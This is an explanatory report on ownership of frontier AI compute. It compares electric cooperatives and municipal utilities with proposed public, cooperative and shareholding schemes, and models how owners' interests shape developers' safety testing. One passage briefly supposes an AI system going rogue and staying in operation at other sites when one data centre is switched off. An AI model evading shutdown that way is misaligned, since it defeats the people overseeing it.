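# Cooperative and Public Ownership of Frontier Compute and Its Effect on Developers' Incentives

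## Who owns frontier compute and who owns electric utilities

Frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their day, need enormous amounts of computing equipment, and companies with shareholders own nearly all of it. By contrast, an electric cooperative belongs to the households and businesses that buy its power, and a municipal utility belongs to a city or local district. People who want to bring either form of ownership to AI expect it to change the incentives of developers, the organisations that train frontier models, so that they make different decisions about safety and access when the machines belong to their users or to the public.

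A developer that has finished training a model can release it this week or spend three more months testing it for dangerous behaviour. If it waits, its shareholders lose three months of sales and perhaps a lead over a rival. The company that owns the computers may lose nothing if it charges a fixed rent, or quite a lot if its income rises with use of the model. Customers get the model later, but with fewer faults if the testing works. People who never use the model also stand to gain from the delay, because someone else could use it to harm them, for instance by attacking a hospital's network. As bystanders, they have no vote in either company. The developer's managers decide, and they answer to its board. The owner of the computers has a say only if a rental contract provides one or if it also owns the developer.

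### What frontier compute consists of

Frontier compute means the chips, data centres and electric power used to train and run the most capable current models. The chips are specialised processors from Nvidia or custom designs from companies such as Google and Amazon. They fill warehouses that draw as much power as small cities, and builders can take the largest from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a running survey that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits.

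Developers use this equipment for two jobs. Training produces the model by running a huge body of data through thousands of linked chips for weeks or months and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer each user request. Developers pay for training before release, and the cost is the same whether ten people or a billion use the model, while the cost of serving grows with every request. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and training. A year earlier, research and training had taken the larger share, most of it for experiments rather than final training runs. A developer deciding whether to spend three more months testing a new model has therefore already paid to train it, and earns nothing from it until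 it starts serving customers.

A developer can own its compute, rent it, or belong to the company that owns it. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, owns large data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly use machines owned by their parent companies, and they share those machines with search, advertising and (at Google) outside cloud customers.

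SpaceXAI rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, as does Google, whose own laboratory competes with Anthropic. Ownership of the machines can also be unclear. Epoch AI credits some data centres to a technology company although outside investors own part of them, and a company may pledge a data centre to its lenders as collateral. A practical definition of "compute owner" is therefore whoever holds title to the compute and decides who may use it and on what terms.

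### The largest owners

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the latest quarter in Epoch AI's 2026 count. Their share was 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google owns by far the most. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around a quarter of the AI compute that chipmakers have sold since 2022. Chinese companies together hold just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The rest, under a quarter of the total, belongs to SpaceXAI, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, smaller businesses, universities and governments.

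Epoch compiles these estimates from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. They also include a lot of equipment that frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ranks advertisements, recommends videos or serves ordinary cloud customers. A new kind of owner could therefore matter to frontier developers while holding only a small share of the world's AI chips, provided that those chips were at very large sites.

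Analysts compare such sites in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, on the low-precision arithmetic that AI work relies on. The conversion is rough, since chips with equal peak speeds can perform differently on a real job. The five largest known sites in late November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates, with the users that Epoch AI lists for each, were these:

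| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

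For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Meta's is the only one of the five sites where the owner and user are the same company. Epoch names no cooperative or city as an owner on its longer list of sites. The owner closest to a state on that list is G42, which has close ties to the government of Abu Dhabi and owns a site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates.

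Governments own very fast computers, but the usual rankings overstate their position in AI computing. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, the June 2026 edition of the standard supercomputer ranking, lists five machines that exceed exascale (a billion billion calculations a second), all at national laboratories or public computing centres. But that ranking measures performance on the high-precision arithmetic used in physics and engineering. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top, has no dedicated AI accelerators and placed fourth on the test closest to AI work.

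The better comparison is with El Capitan, a machine with over 44,000 AMD processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In May 2025 it was the largest known public machine for AI, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimated that it had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, then the largest private cluster. Colossus had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the time, so El Capitan had fewer than 50,000. Colossus 2 is now roughly thirty or more times the size of El Capitan.

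The United States is still adding public supercomputers. Lux went live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026 as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). A much larger machine, Solstice, is due at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). One Blackwell chip is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so Solstice would have around a sixth of the compute that Colossus 2 already has.

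In Epoch AI's database of large clusters, the computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, but that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold, and the private share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The true public share is probably below the remaining 20 per cent, because the database is a sample and national laboratories publicise their machines more readily than companies do. Several governments and campaigners plan to change the balance, but as of late 2026 frontier compute is investor-owned almost by definition.

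### Four kinds of electric utility

Electric utilities in the United States have several kinds of owner. An investor-owned utility belongs to shareholders, who supply capital and receive the profit. An electric cooperative is a non-profit utility that belongs to its customers, each of whom has one vote for the board. A municipal utility belongs to a city or local district, and elected or appointed officials run it. Federal utilities, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), belong to the national government and sell most of their power wholesale, much of it to cooperatives and municipal utilities.

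| | Investor-owned | Cooperative | Municipal | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies capital | Shareholders and lenders | Members, through surplus the utility retains, and lenders | Bondholders and customers | The Treasury and bondholders |
| Who votes | Shareholders, by number of shares | Members, one vote each | Local voters, directly or through the council | No customer vote; the president or a cabinet secretary appoints those in charge |
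| Who receives any surplus | Shareholders | Members, in proportion to purchases | The city budget, or customers through lower rates | Nobody directly; it repays debt, pays for plant or lowers rates |
| Who regulates rates | A state commission | Usually the utility's own board | Usually the council or utility board | Congress and federal agencies |
| Share of US utilities | 5% | 26% | 59% | Not counted here |
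| Share of US customers | 66% | 13% | 15% | Not counted here |

The shares come from the American Public Power Association, the municipal utilities' trade body, whose municipal figures include other local public systems. They do not add up to 100 per cent because they leave out federal agencies, power marketers and a few smaller categories. The average investor-owned company has about fifty times as many customers as the average public system. Cooperatives vary widely in size. Roanoke Electric Cooperative in North Carolina has about 12,000 members, while Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia has more than 170,000.

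Few cooperative members knowingly invest in their utility. When a cooperative takes in more than it spends, it credits the difference to members' accounts in proportion to the power they bought, and it may keep the cash for years as working capital. These balances are called capital credits. Jim Cooper, then a congressman from Tennessee, estimated in 2008 that a typical member had $1,824 in them, according to *Grassroots Democracies?*, a history of cooperative and public power.

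Most of the expensive plant is owned one level above the local cooperatives. Cooperatives serve 13 per cent of customers but produce only 4 per cent of the country's electricity. Many buy their power from a generation and transmission cooperative, a wholesale supplier that a group of local cooperatives owns jointly. NineStar Connect, which has some 17,000 members in central Indiana, buys its power this way from the Wabash Valley Power Alliance. A member household votes for NineStar's board, and NineStar is one of several members of the Alliance.

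The differences in regulation shown in the table follow from the differences in voting rights. States regulate investor-owned utilities because customers who can neither vote nor switch supplier need some other protection. Cooperatives and municipal utilities are mostly exempt from state rate regulation, and typically pay no federal, state or local taxes, on the premise that their communities already control them. *Grassroots Democracies?* finds that premise true of some utilities and badly wrong about others. Exempt utilities still face other regulation; for example, a nuclear plant needs a federal safety licence whoever owns it.

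*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI, sorting the ways of governing data, models and compute into market, state and commons. The paper distinguishes a commons from a firm or a regulator mainly by whether most of the people a rule affects can take part in changing it. An electric cooperative formally meets that test, while an investor-owned utility does not. A municipal utility is harder to classify because the paper treats the state as writing rules for other people's property, whereas a city with a power company owns the property itself. Public ownership and public regulation are separate tools, and a government can use either without the other.

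### How cooperatives and public power grew

Most of this mix of ownership dates from the 1930s. In the middle of that decade, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity but only about one in ten farms did, because private companies saw little profit in running miles of line to reach a few customers. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to build dams and sell power in one of the poorest parts of the country. Two years later President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money at low interest for rural lines, and farmers formed cooperatives to borrow it; Roanoke's dates from 1936. In the same period hundreds of towns took over private utilities or set up public agencies to distribute power, partly with federal help. *Grassroots Democracies?* records that by 1967 nearly a thousand cooperatives covered most of the country's land area and served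 about a tenth of its people. David Lilienthal, the TVA's chairman, cited his agency and its work as examples of "democracy at the grassroots".

Electric cooperatives spread on government credit, and the farmers of 1936 only had to serve areas where investors had declined to build. Investors are building frontier compute, by contrast, faster than any public body has managed to, so a cooperative or public owner would have to compete with them or buy them out.

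Electricity is still a useful comparison because it is one of the few large industries in which all these types of owners sell the same product side by side. A kilowatt-hour from a cooperative is identical to one from an investor-owned company in the next county, so the product cannot explain differences in price, safety or service. But those differences may come from territory rather than ownership. Cooperatives mostly serve sparsely populated areas, where each mile of line has few customers to pay for it, and a fair comparison of owners has to account for that.

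## Proposals for public or member-owned compute

Cooperative and public ownership of frontier compute exists so far only as proposals, most of them from 2026, by politicians, law professors, commentators and advocates of cooperatives. The proposals have overlapping names, such as "public AI", "nationalisation" and "AI as a utility", but differ greatly in what they would transfer. The table groups them by this difference.

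| What changes hands | Who would vote | Who would pay | What the new owner or regulator could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the shares in AI companies | A federal commission, alongside existing shareholders | Existing shareholders, whose stakes would halve | Board matters, including when to release a model |
| A small non-voting stake | Nobody new | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys | How to spend the returns |
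| Whole developers | Congress, or several governments | Taxpayers | What to train, when to release it and to whom |
| Compute, to a government | Elected or appointed officials | Taxpayers and users | Who may rent, at what price and on what conditions |
| Compute, to a cooperative | Members | Members and lenders | Who may rent, at what price and on what conditions |
| Nothing; the rules change | Nobody new | Companies and their customers | Whatever the law covers, such as testing or fair access |

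### Shares in developers

The most ambitious share proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on 18 June 2026. It would tax every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Companies would pay in new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of their stock. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, explains in *An End to AI Competition?* that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more, so an investor who had owned 10 per cent would end up with 5. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the Treasury's holding to 60 per cent.

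The shares would go into a fund that pays out 5 per cent of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, puts the first payments at more than $1,000 for every American. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the first payments could take a long time to arrive. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

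A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. At most four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove members only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. The commission could still be captured, because whoever holds the presidency and the two congressional leadership posts controls the choice of candidates.

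Shareholders rarely vote on anything as specific as a release date, so the commission would influence companies mostly through the directors it put on their boards. Under the Senate bill, those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. If a developer could release a model now or test it for three more months, a government director could vote for the tests without having to show that they would be profitable. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needs a majority of shares, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

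The bill would also give companies 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else they do. Google's AI laboratory could no longer share a parent company with its search engine. However, the bill counts chips, data centres and large models as AI businesses, so one company could still own all three. The public would get a half stake in each compute owner, such as CoreWeave, and in each developer that rents from it.

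The American Action Forum objects that such directors would bring politics into the boardroom. A company could use them to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning government contracts, and its suppliers might put more effort into winning favor with the White House than into their products. The Forum also objects to one owner having directors at rival companies. US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors, and the bill forbids the commission to coordinate how rivals compete. But the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the government's directors have the same goals.

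The ban also has a drawback for safety. A developer that delays a release on its own may lose customers to a rival, while an owner with a half stake in every developer could press them all to wait the same three months. A court might well treat that as coordination. The commission would then have to argue for each delay company by company, and the bill would lose one of the better safety arguments for a common owner.

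Ten days before the bill appeared, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected the idea in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It argues that competition between companies shows which technologies work, and that officials who own shares would end up choosing the winners. It prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. Senator Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so he and his critics partly agree about what the bill would do but disagree about whether that would be bad.

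The commission's votes could also speed up a release. President Trump would choose the first commissioners if the bill passed during his term, and he opposes AI regulation because he thinks it could put companies out of business (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). However, Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading developers, but said in September 2026 that the government "might" take shares in them, as it did with 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI had reportedly offered 5 per cent in July, according to Stan. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports stakes of about this size, provided they stay passive. A separate fund would hold them and have its votes capped or suspended,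 because a government that owns part of a company may hesitate to investigate it or enforce the law against it.

A passive stake would not change who makes decisions about safety and access. Kalash would instead seek those benefits through bargaining. A developer that wants public compute, chips or defence contracts would have to offer something in return, such as safety testing or cheap computing for universities. A government could make the same bargain without owning any shares.

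The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an open global investment model that would spread ownership more widely still. Developers would remain ordinary companies, and people and governments anywhere in the world could buy their shares. The host government would keep its powers to tax and regulate, so a risky project would need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's. Critics reply that the model would legitimize an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, some of whom they blame for making a catastrophe more likely. It would also do little to change what shareholders want, since investors in any country hope the share price will rise.

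### Whole developers

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose that the government wait for investors to lose interest in the two companies before taking them over. They point out that a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail for these reasons, the government would divide each in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, answerable to Congress. The part that runs them would become a set of local or regional utilities, with strict rules for balancing their fees against the money they need for new equipment.

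This proposal would change release decisions more directly than the others, because a national laboratory could test its model for three more months without disappointing shareholders. Congress could also limit training based on its cost and public benefit, whereas competing companies now each pay for their own very large training runs. Schneier and Sanders hope that public laboratories would stop pursuing artificial general intelligence and concentrate on making AI useful.

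The plan has some large gaps. It covers only two developers, and a crash that ruined them might spare Google and Meta, which have other income and could keep racing. Researchers would move to civil-service pay, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave for the remaining private laboratories. There is also less to divide than the plan implies, because both developers rent most of their data centres. A government that took them over would acquire their staff, models and rental contracts, but would have to buy or build data centres to create the local utilities.

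Others argue for nationalisation on security grounds. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of a few very rich people. Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, has outlined an international version in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training through a public-private partnership. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by large technology companies or a single state. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give governments a practical reason to join. The effect on developers' incentives would depend largely on how the partners divided the votes. If the private partners kept control of releases, their investors could press for an early launch much as they do now.

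### Compute alone

A public option is a publicly owned service that operates alongside private ones. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, proposed one for AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want the federal government to build more data centres, run its own cloud service on them, organise public data for training and hire staff to develop models. The plan includes a public developer, but a government could adopt the data centres and cloud service without one.

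Proponents of a public option argue that a government that depends on a few contractors can end up overpaying, while one with its own experts can better judge contractors' offers. They also argue that the government should be at the front of safety research because the heads of leading AI companies themselves warn of catastrophe. The proposal would leave private developers as they are, affecting them only if the public option competed with their models or if they wanted to rent space on its machines.

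Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, responds to the proposal almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI* and considers staffing the biggest problem. Sitaraman and Pascal expect "mission-driven" experts to cost less than contractors, but Lockwood replies that leading AI researchers are unaffordable by any normal public standard and that more money alone would not keep them. Lockwood also argues that the government would have to duplicate a huge private build-out, which would cost far more than the public services it was meant to support. And unlike electric utilities, whose customers cannot move, AI companies face competitors worldwide and could build in countries with lighter rules.

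The point about staff is strong against public models but weaker against public data centres. Lockwood gives a counterexample in the supercomputers of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which contractors have built and run for decades with what Lockwood considers great success. A government can therefore own large computers without employing everyone who designs them. But even El Capitan is far below frontier scale, so these examples don't establish that the approach would work there.

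Cooperatives could own compute too, and the effect would depend a lot on who the members were. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers* describes one version in which the members are organisations that build or study AI, such as small developers, data cooperatives and research institutes. Their position would be like that of the local utilities that jointly own a generation and transmission cooperative. The Consortium suggests they might accept lower profits to charge less to other cooperatives and to groups in poorer countries.

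In another version, the members are the people who live near the data centre. They would share the profits, as the owners of some community wind farms do, and could cut its power in an emergency or when its electricity use conflicted with other local needs. Many might also use its services, but most of a data centre's customers live elsewhere. The closest equivalent to an electric cooperative would be one whose members were the customers of a finished AI service, wherever they lived, with one vote each.

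Developers want cheap and plentiful compute. Customers want good service at a low price, and they have some interest in thorough testing because faulty models harm them. Neighbours care about noise, water and their electricity bills. Most bystanders would not belong to a cooperative of developers, customers or neighbours.

The Consortium also discusses whether shareholders would switch off an AI system that had gone rogue. Neighbours who owned a data centre could turn off its power, but they would lose income, and a widely used model would keep running at other sites. They would have much firmer control over local water and electricity than over the model. As evidence that cooperative computing can last, the Consortium cites GAD eG, which ran data centres for German cooperative banks from 1963 to 2015.

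### New rules for the present owners

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he foresees intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water", and Sitaraman (2026) discusses this remark in *AI as a Public Utility*. A utility in this sense can have shareholders and still be regulated, as investor-owned electric companies are. Sitaraman's two main questions are which parts of the AI supply chain need this kind of regulation and which legal tools suit each part.

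Sitaraman and Pascal had earlier suggested two such tools, both of which have been used to regulate infrastructure. One is structural separation, which would stop the same company from making chips, running a cloud service and developing models. The precedent is the railways, where a railway that owned a coal mine could refuse to carry a rival's coal or charge a ruinous price for it. The Senate bill would instead separate AI from other businesses but leave chips, data centres and models together. The other tool is a neutrality rule, which would require a cloud company to serve all customers on equal terms.

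Lockwood doubts the comparison because coal and railways each have many other uses, whereas an AI data centre is useless without chips, which are useless without a model. Even so, Google and SpaceXAI have a conflict of interest because they both rent computing capacity to Anthropic and compete with it, so each has a reason to favour its own laboratory when capacity runs short.

A neutrality rule would help a small developer get access to compute, but it could work against safety. A cloud company that must serve everyone equally cannot turn away a developer for careless testing unless the law makes an exception. Public and cooperative owners would face the same problem if their charters promised equal access.

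Other rules would deal with dangerous models directly. Belfield's suggestions include risk assessments, government approval before very large training runs, reports from data centres on how customers use them, and checks before release. Such a rule could require the three months of testing from every developer at once, whoever owned the machines, and the government would not have to buy anything. The regulator would need to understand the models well enough to set the test and have enough political support to enforce it. Kalash, who favours public stakes, would also leave safety to general laws and independent regulators rather than use the state's shareholding to regulate it.

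Some analysts use "soft nationalisation" to mean a gradual build-up of such powers. In their account, the government would begin with oversight and might later vet a developer's customers, restrict its research or direct where compute goes, eventually gaining a great deal of control without owning the company. They think a complete takeover is unlikely, partly because AI laboratories are so closely tied to other parts of some of the world's largest companies. R Street uses the phrase to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing deals.

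### Owning compute without owning the developer

A public or cooperative compute owner would have about as much control over a developer that rents from it as an electric cooperative has over a chemical plant that buys its power. The cooperative could cut the plant off or write conditions into the supply contract, but the plant's own managers decide how to store its chlorine.

If a public authority bought the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, the authority would collect the rent, but Anthropic's managers and board would still decide when to release the next model. The authority could offer a lease that required three more months of testing before Anthropic served a new model from the site. But Anthropic can copy a trained model to other machines, and it also rents from Google and SpaceXAI. If they had room and did not require the extra testing, Anthropic could release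 the model from their data centres on the original date.

Owning shares in a developer, unlike owning only its compute, would give the public influence over its decisions. A commission with half the votes in OpenAI could push for a delay without owning any chips, although OpenAI would probably still owe rent to Microsoft and Oracle during the delay. Owning half of Meta's AI business would bring influence over both its data centres and its models. If the public bought only the data centres, Meta would rent them and keep control of its models.

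A compute owner's power over its tenant therefore depends on what else the tenant can rent. When large sites are scarce, a developer may accept a testing condition because refusing would delay it by more than three months. When other sites have spare capacity, the condition would bind the developer only if most other large owners imposed it too, or if the law required it.

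## How an owner's interests reach a developer's safety decisions

A new owner would want three more months of testing only if the benefit to that owner exceeded the cost, and would get them only if the managers complied. Economists have studied both conditions, mostly for farms, prisons and stock exchanges. Their theories explain why customers or governments own some organisations, and a small model can apply the main points to a single safety test.

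### Why customers own some firms

*The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, sets out a leading theory of who owns firms, which he restated in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006). In this theory, owners have the right to control a firm and to keep whatever it earns after paying everyone else. They nearly always come from among the firm's "patrons", the people who buy from it or supply it with labour, materials or capital. Investors are patrons because they supply capital, so Hansmann describes an ordinary company as a kind of capital cooperative.

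A firm can take advantage of patrons who don't own it. A power company with no competitors can overcharge households, and a seller can cheat customers who cannot check the goods. Early in the twentieth century, farmers had no good way to tell what was in a bag of fertiliser. Investor-owned producers exploited this, so farmers formed cooperatives to make their own. Once farmers could verify the quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules, investor-owned firms won the business back.

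Ownership has costs as well. Owners have to bear losses, supervise managers and agree with one another. Hansmann thinks that agreement is the hardest of these, because firms with many owners nearly always have owners with very similar interests. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, for example, although handling several would spread their risk. The efficient owner is the group for which this total is lowest:

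> the cost of ownership by that group + the cost of dealing by contract with every group of patrons when that group owns the firm

AI users are like the fertiliser buyers in that they can't easily judge how dangerous a model is. But they include hospitals, programmers, students and advertisers, who want different things from a developer and would find it hard to run one together.

The total also leaves out costs to bystanders, who never deal with the firm, so the owner that minimizes patrons' costs could be dangerous for everyone else. In *Are cooperatives more virtuous than corporations?*, Heath likewise separates benefits to members from benefits to others. Cooperatives do a great deal for their members, but Heath's answer to the title question is "basically no".

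Customers can be worse owners than investors. *Conflict and consensus in a theory of firm ownership with public goods* (Abrardi, Colombo and Mori, 2018) models a monopoly whose product can harm people who do not buy it. Investors keep the price high and therefore sell less. Customers who own the firm have no reason to overcharge themselves, so they use more of the product, which does more harm to outsiders. Investors are the better owners only if the harm is so large that outsiders would prefer them. A cooperative that made AI cheaper could similarly increase misuse along with useful work.

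### Quality that a contract cannot specify

A government that wants a service can employ people to provide it or pay a contractor. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares the two, with prisons as its main example. A contract can set the number of beds in a prison, but it cannot cover every situation in which a guard might use force. Whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open, a power that economists call residual control.

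In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also damages quality, or into improving quality. Let s(e) be the money saved by cost-cutting effort e, d(e) the damage it does to quality, and g(i) the net benefit of effort i on improvements. A prime means the effect of one more dollar's worth of effort.

| Who decides | Cuts costs until | Improves quality until |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | s′(e) − d′(e) = 1 | g′(i) = 1 |
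| A private owner-manager | s′(e) = 1 | ½ g′(i) = 1 |
| A public manager | ½ λ[s′(e) − d′(e)] = 1 | ½ λ g′(i) = 1 |

The private manager keeps the savings from cost cuts while the public suffers the damage, so the manager ignores the damage and cuts costs too far. The public manager needs the government's approval for any change and gets only part of the gain. Even if the government would lose the whole gain by replacing the public manager, that manager stops once another dollar of effort would bring less than two dollars of net benefit. In this model, private management is therefore always cheaper than public management, but its quality can be higher or lower.

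Public ownership is better than private ownership if the harm from cutting costs is nearly as large as the savings and private managers have little advantage in improving quality. Hart and colleagues think these conditions probably hold for prisons, especially maximum-security ones. They favour private weapons makers because innovation matters a great deal in weapons and the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract.

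Safety testing for AI is currently closer to the prison case. A contract can require three months of testing, but it can't easily specify how hard testers must look for dangerous behaviour or how they should handle an ambiguous result. A developer could hire less experienced testers and still meet every term. If tests became as standard as those for weapons, a government could require them without changing ownership. Safety also depends on inventing better methods, and in this model public managers have weak incentives to innovate.

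Swedish studies differ on whether private provision harms the quality of public services. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, studied ambulances in Stockholm County, where chance largely determined whether a patient got a public or a private one. The private ambulances cost less and had better response times, which their contracts covered. But their patients had a 1.4 per cent higher risk of dying within three years, and the companies had apparently saved money on the quality of their staff. Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Privatization and quality*, found that opening elderly care to private providers reduced mortality, though competition increased at the same time. Ownership alone therefore doesn't determine quality, even within one country.

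The 1997 model also assumes an honest official who wants what is best for society. If politicians are corrupt, Hart and colleagues expect too much privatisation, because a private owner can pay a bigger bribe than a manager who might soon be replaced. They expect too much public ownership if politicians reward their supporters with jobs.

### Customers who vote and customers who leave

An investor-owned firm responds most to its marginal customers, the ones who would leave if the product got slightly worse or more expensive. When a cooperative's members vote, the decision tends to follow the median member, whose preference falls in the middle. *the ownership of firms* (2018), a blog summary of Hansmann's book, explains that this can favour cooperatives because the efficient choice depends on the average customer, and the median member is usually closer to that average than the marginal customer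 is.

Hart and Moore's *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (1998) compares the efficiency of the two kinds of owner. If all members rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the efficient one, while an outside owner typically chooses inefficiently because it caters to the marginal customer. Under perfect competition, the outside owner chooses efficiently but the cooperative typically does not, because it uses any cost advantage to shelter its members from competition and because its median member may differ from the average one. Their earlier paper, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), finds that cooperatives become relatively less efficient as competition grows and as members' interests become more skewed.

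According to Hansmann, brokers owned many stock exchanges as cooperatives when traders had few alternatives, and several exchanges converted to investor ownership when new technology increased competition. Frontier AI is also competitive, which is an efficiency argument against a cooperative developer. But a cost advantage that looks like waste in Hart and Moore's model could also pay for testing that competitors skip.

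### A model of one safety test

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A developer has finished training a model that could cause a disaster costing H. Extra testing costs the owners c and lowers the chance of the disaster from p to q. The owners bear a share t of the harm, so they want the test when

> t(p − q)H > c

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion, the test would cut its chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and testing would cost $300 million, including lost profits from the delay. The test would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, so it is worth doing for society. Owners would agree to it only if they bear more than 30 per cent of the harm. Investors who bear a tenth would save an expected $100 million and refuse, while members who bear half would save $500 million and agree.

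With a share of 0.1, the investors would refuse even a perfect test, because removing the whole 2 per cent risk would save them $200 million, less than the test costs.

Investors bear harm mainly through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Under limited liability, they can lose only what they have put into the company. This test could therefore save shareholders in a developer worth $20 billion at most 1 per cent of that, or $200 million, whether the disaster cost $100 billion or $10 trillion. Shareholders in a developer worth $500 billion have much more to lose, and would want the test if they expected a disaster to destroy the company. Hansmann notes that limited liability for accidents may well be inefficient, and may survive because potential victims are too scattered to organise against it.

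Members bear harm mainly as people who live through the disaster, so a share of one half means about half of the damage would fall on them and their property. With 10 million members, the test costs each one $30 and saves each an average of $50.

Members could still vote against a test that was worth its cost overall if the harm were uneven. Suppose that 4 million members ran hospitals, banks and other likely targets and would each save $110, while the other 6 million would each save $10. The average saving would still be $50, but 60 per cent of the members would vote against the test because they would be paying $30 to save $10.

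A change in the law could have the same effect as a change of owner. If courts made developers pay for 40 per cent of the harm they caused, the test would save investors $400 million, so they would want it themselves. This would work only for disasters that the developer or its insurer could afford to pay for.

### Managers with interests of their own

Owners rarely run the tests. Managers do, and they may lose bonuses or prestige if a rival launches first. Suppose that they value this loss at $100 million, and that they give a weight of k to the owners' net gain and 1 − k to their own. If k is 1, they do exactly what the owners want; if it is 0, they ignore the owners. The members in the example gain $500 million and pay $300 million, a net gain of $200 million, so the managers run the test when

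> 200k − 100(1 − k) > 0

This is true only if k is greater than one third. In practice, k depends on things like whether members vote, whether anyone runs against the sitting directors, and whether the board can tell when managers are understating a danger.

Owners need stronger control when they gain less from the test. Members who bore 35 per cent of the harm would gain only $50 million from it, so k would have to exceed two thirds. Members who only slightly favour a test are therefore unlikely to get it from managers who dislike it.

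Weak control can also make an investor-owned developer safer. Its investors would lose $200 million from a safety test, but its managers might value the test at $100 million because they fear a disaster or want a reputation for care. If the managers give weight k to the investors' valuation and 1 − k to their own, they would run the test when k is below one third. More attentive shareholders would make the test less likely.

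Policyholders formally own mutual life insurers but have almost no control over them, yet these companies have often served their customers well. In the early nineteenth century, an investor-owned insurer could leave policyholders with nothing by gambling with their premiums or paying them out as dividends. A mutual had no shareholders to benefit from that. Hansmann concludes that vulnerable customers mainly need a firm that nobody else owns, and that their own control over it matters much less.

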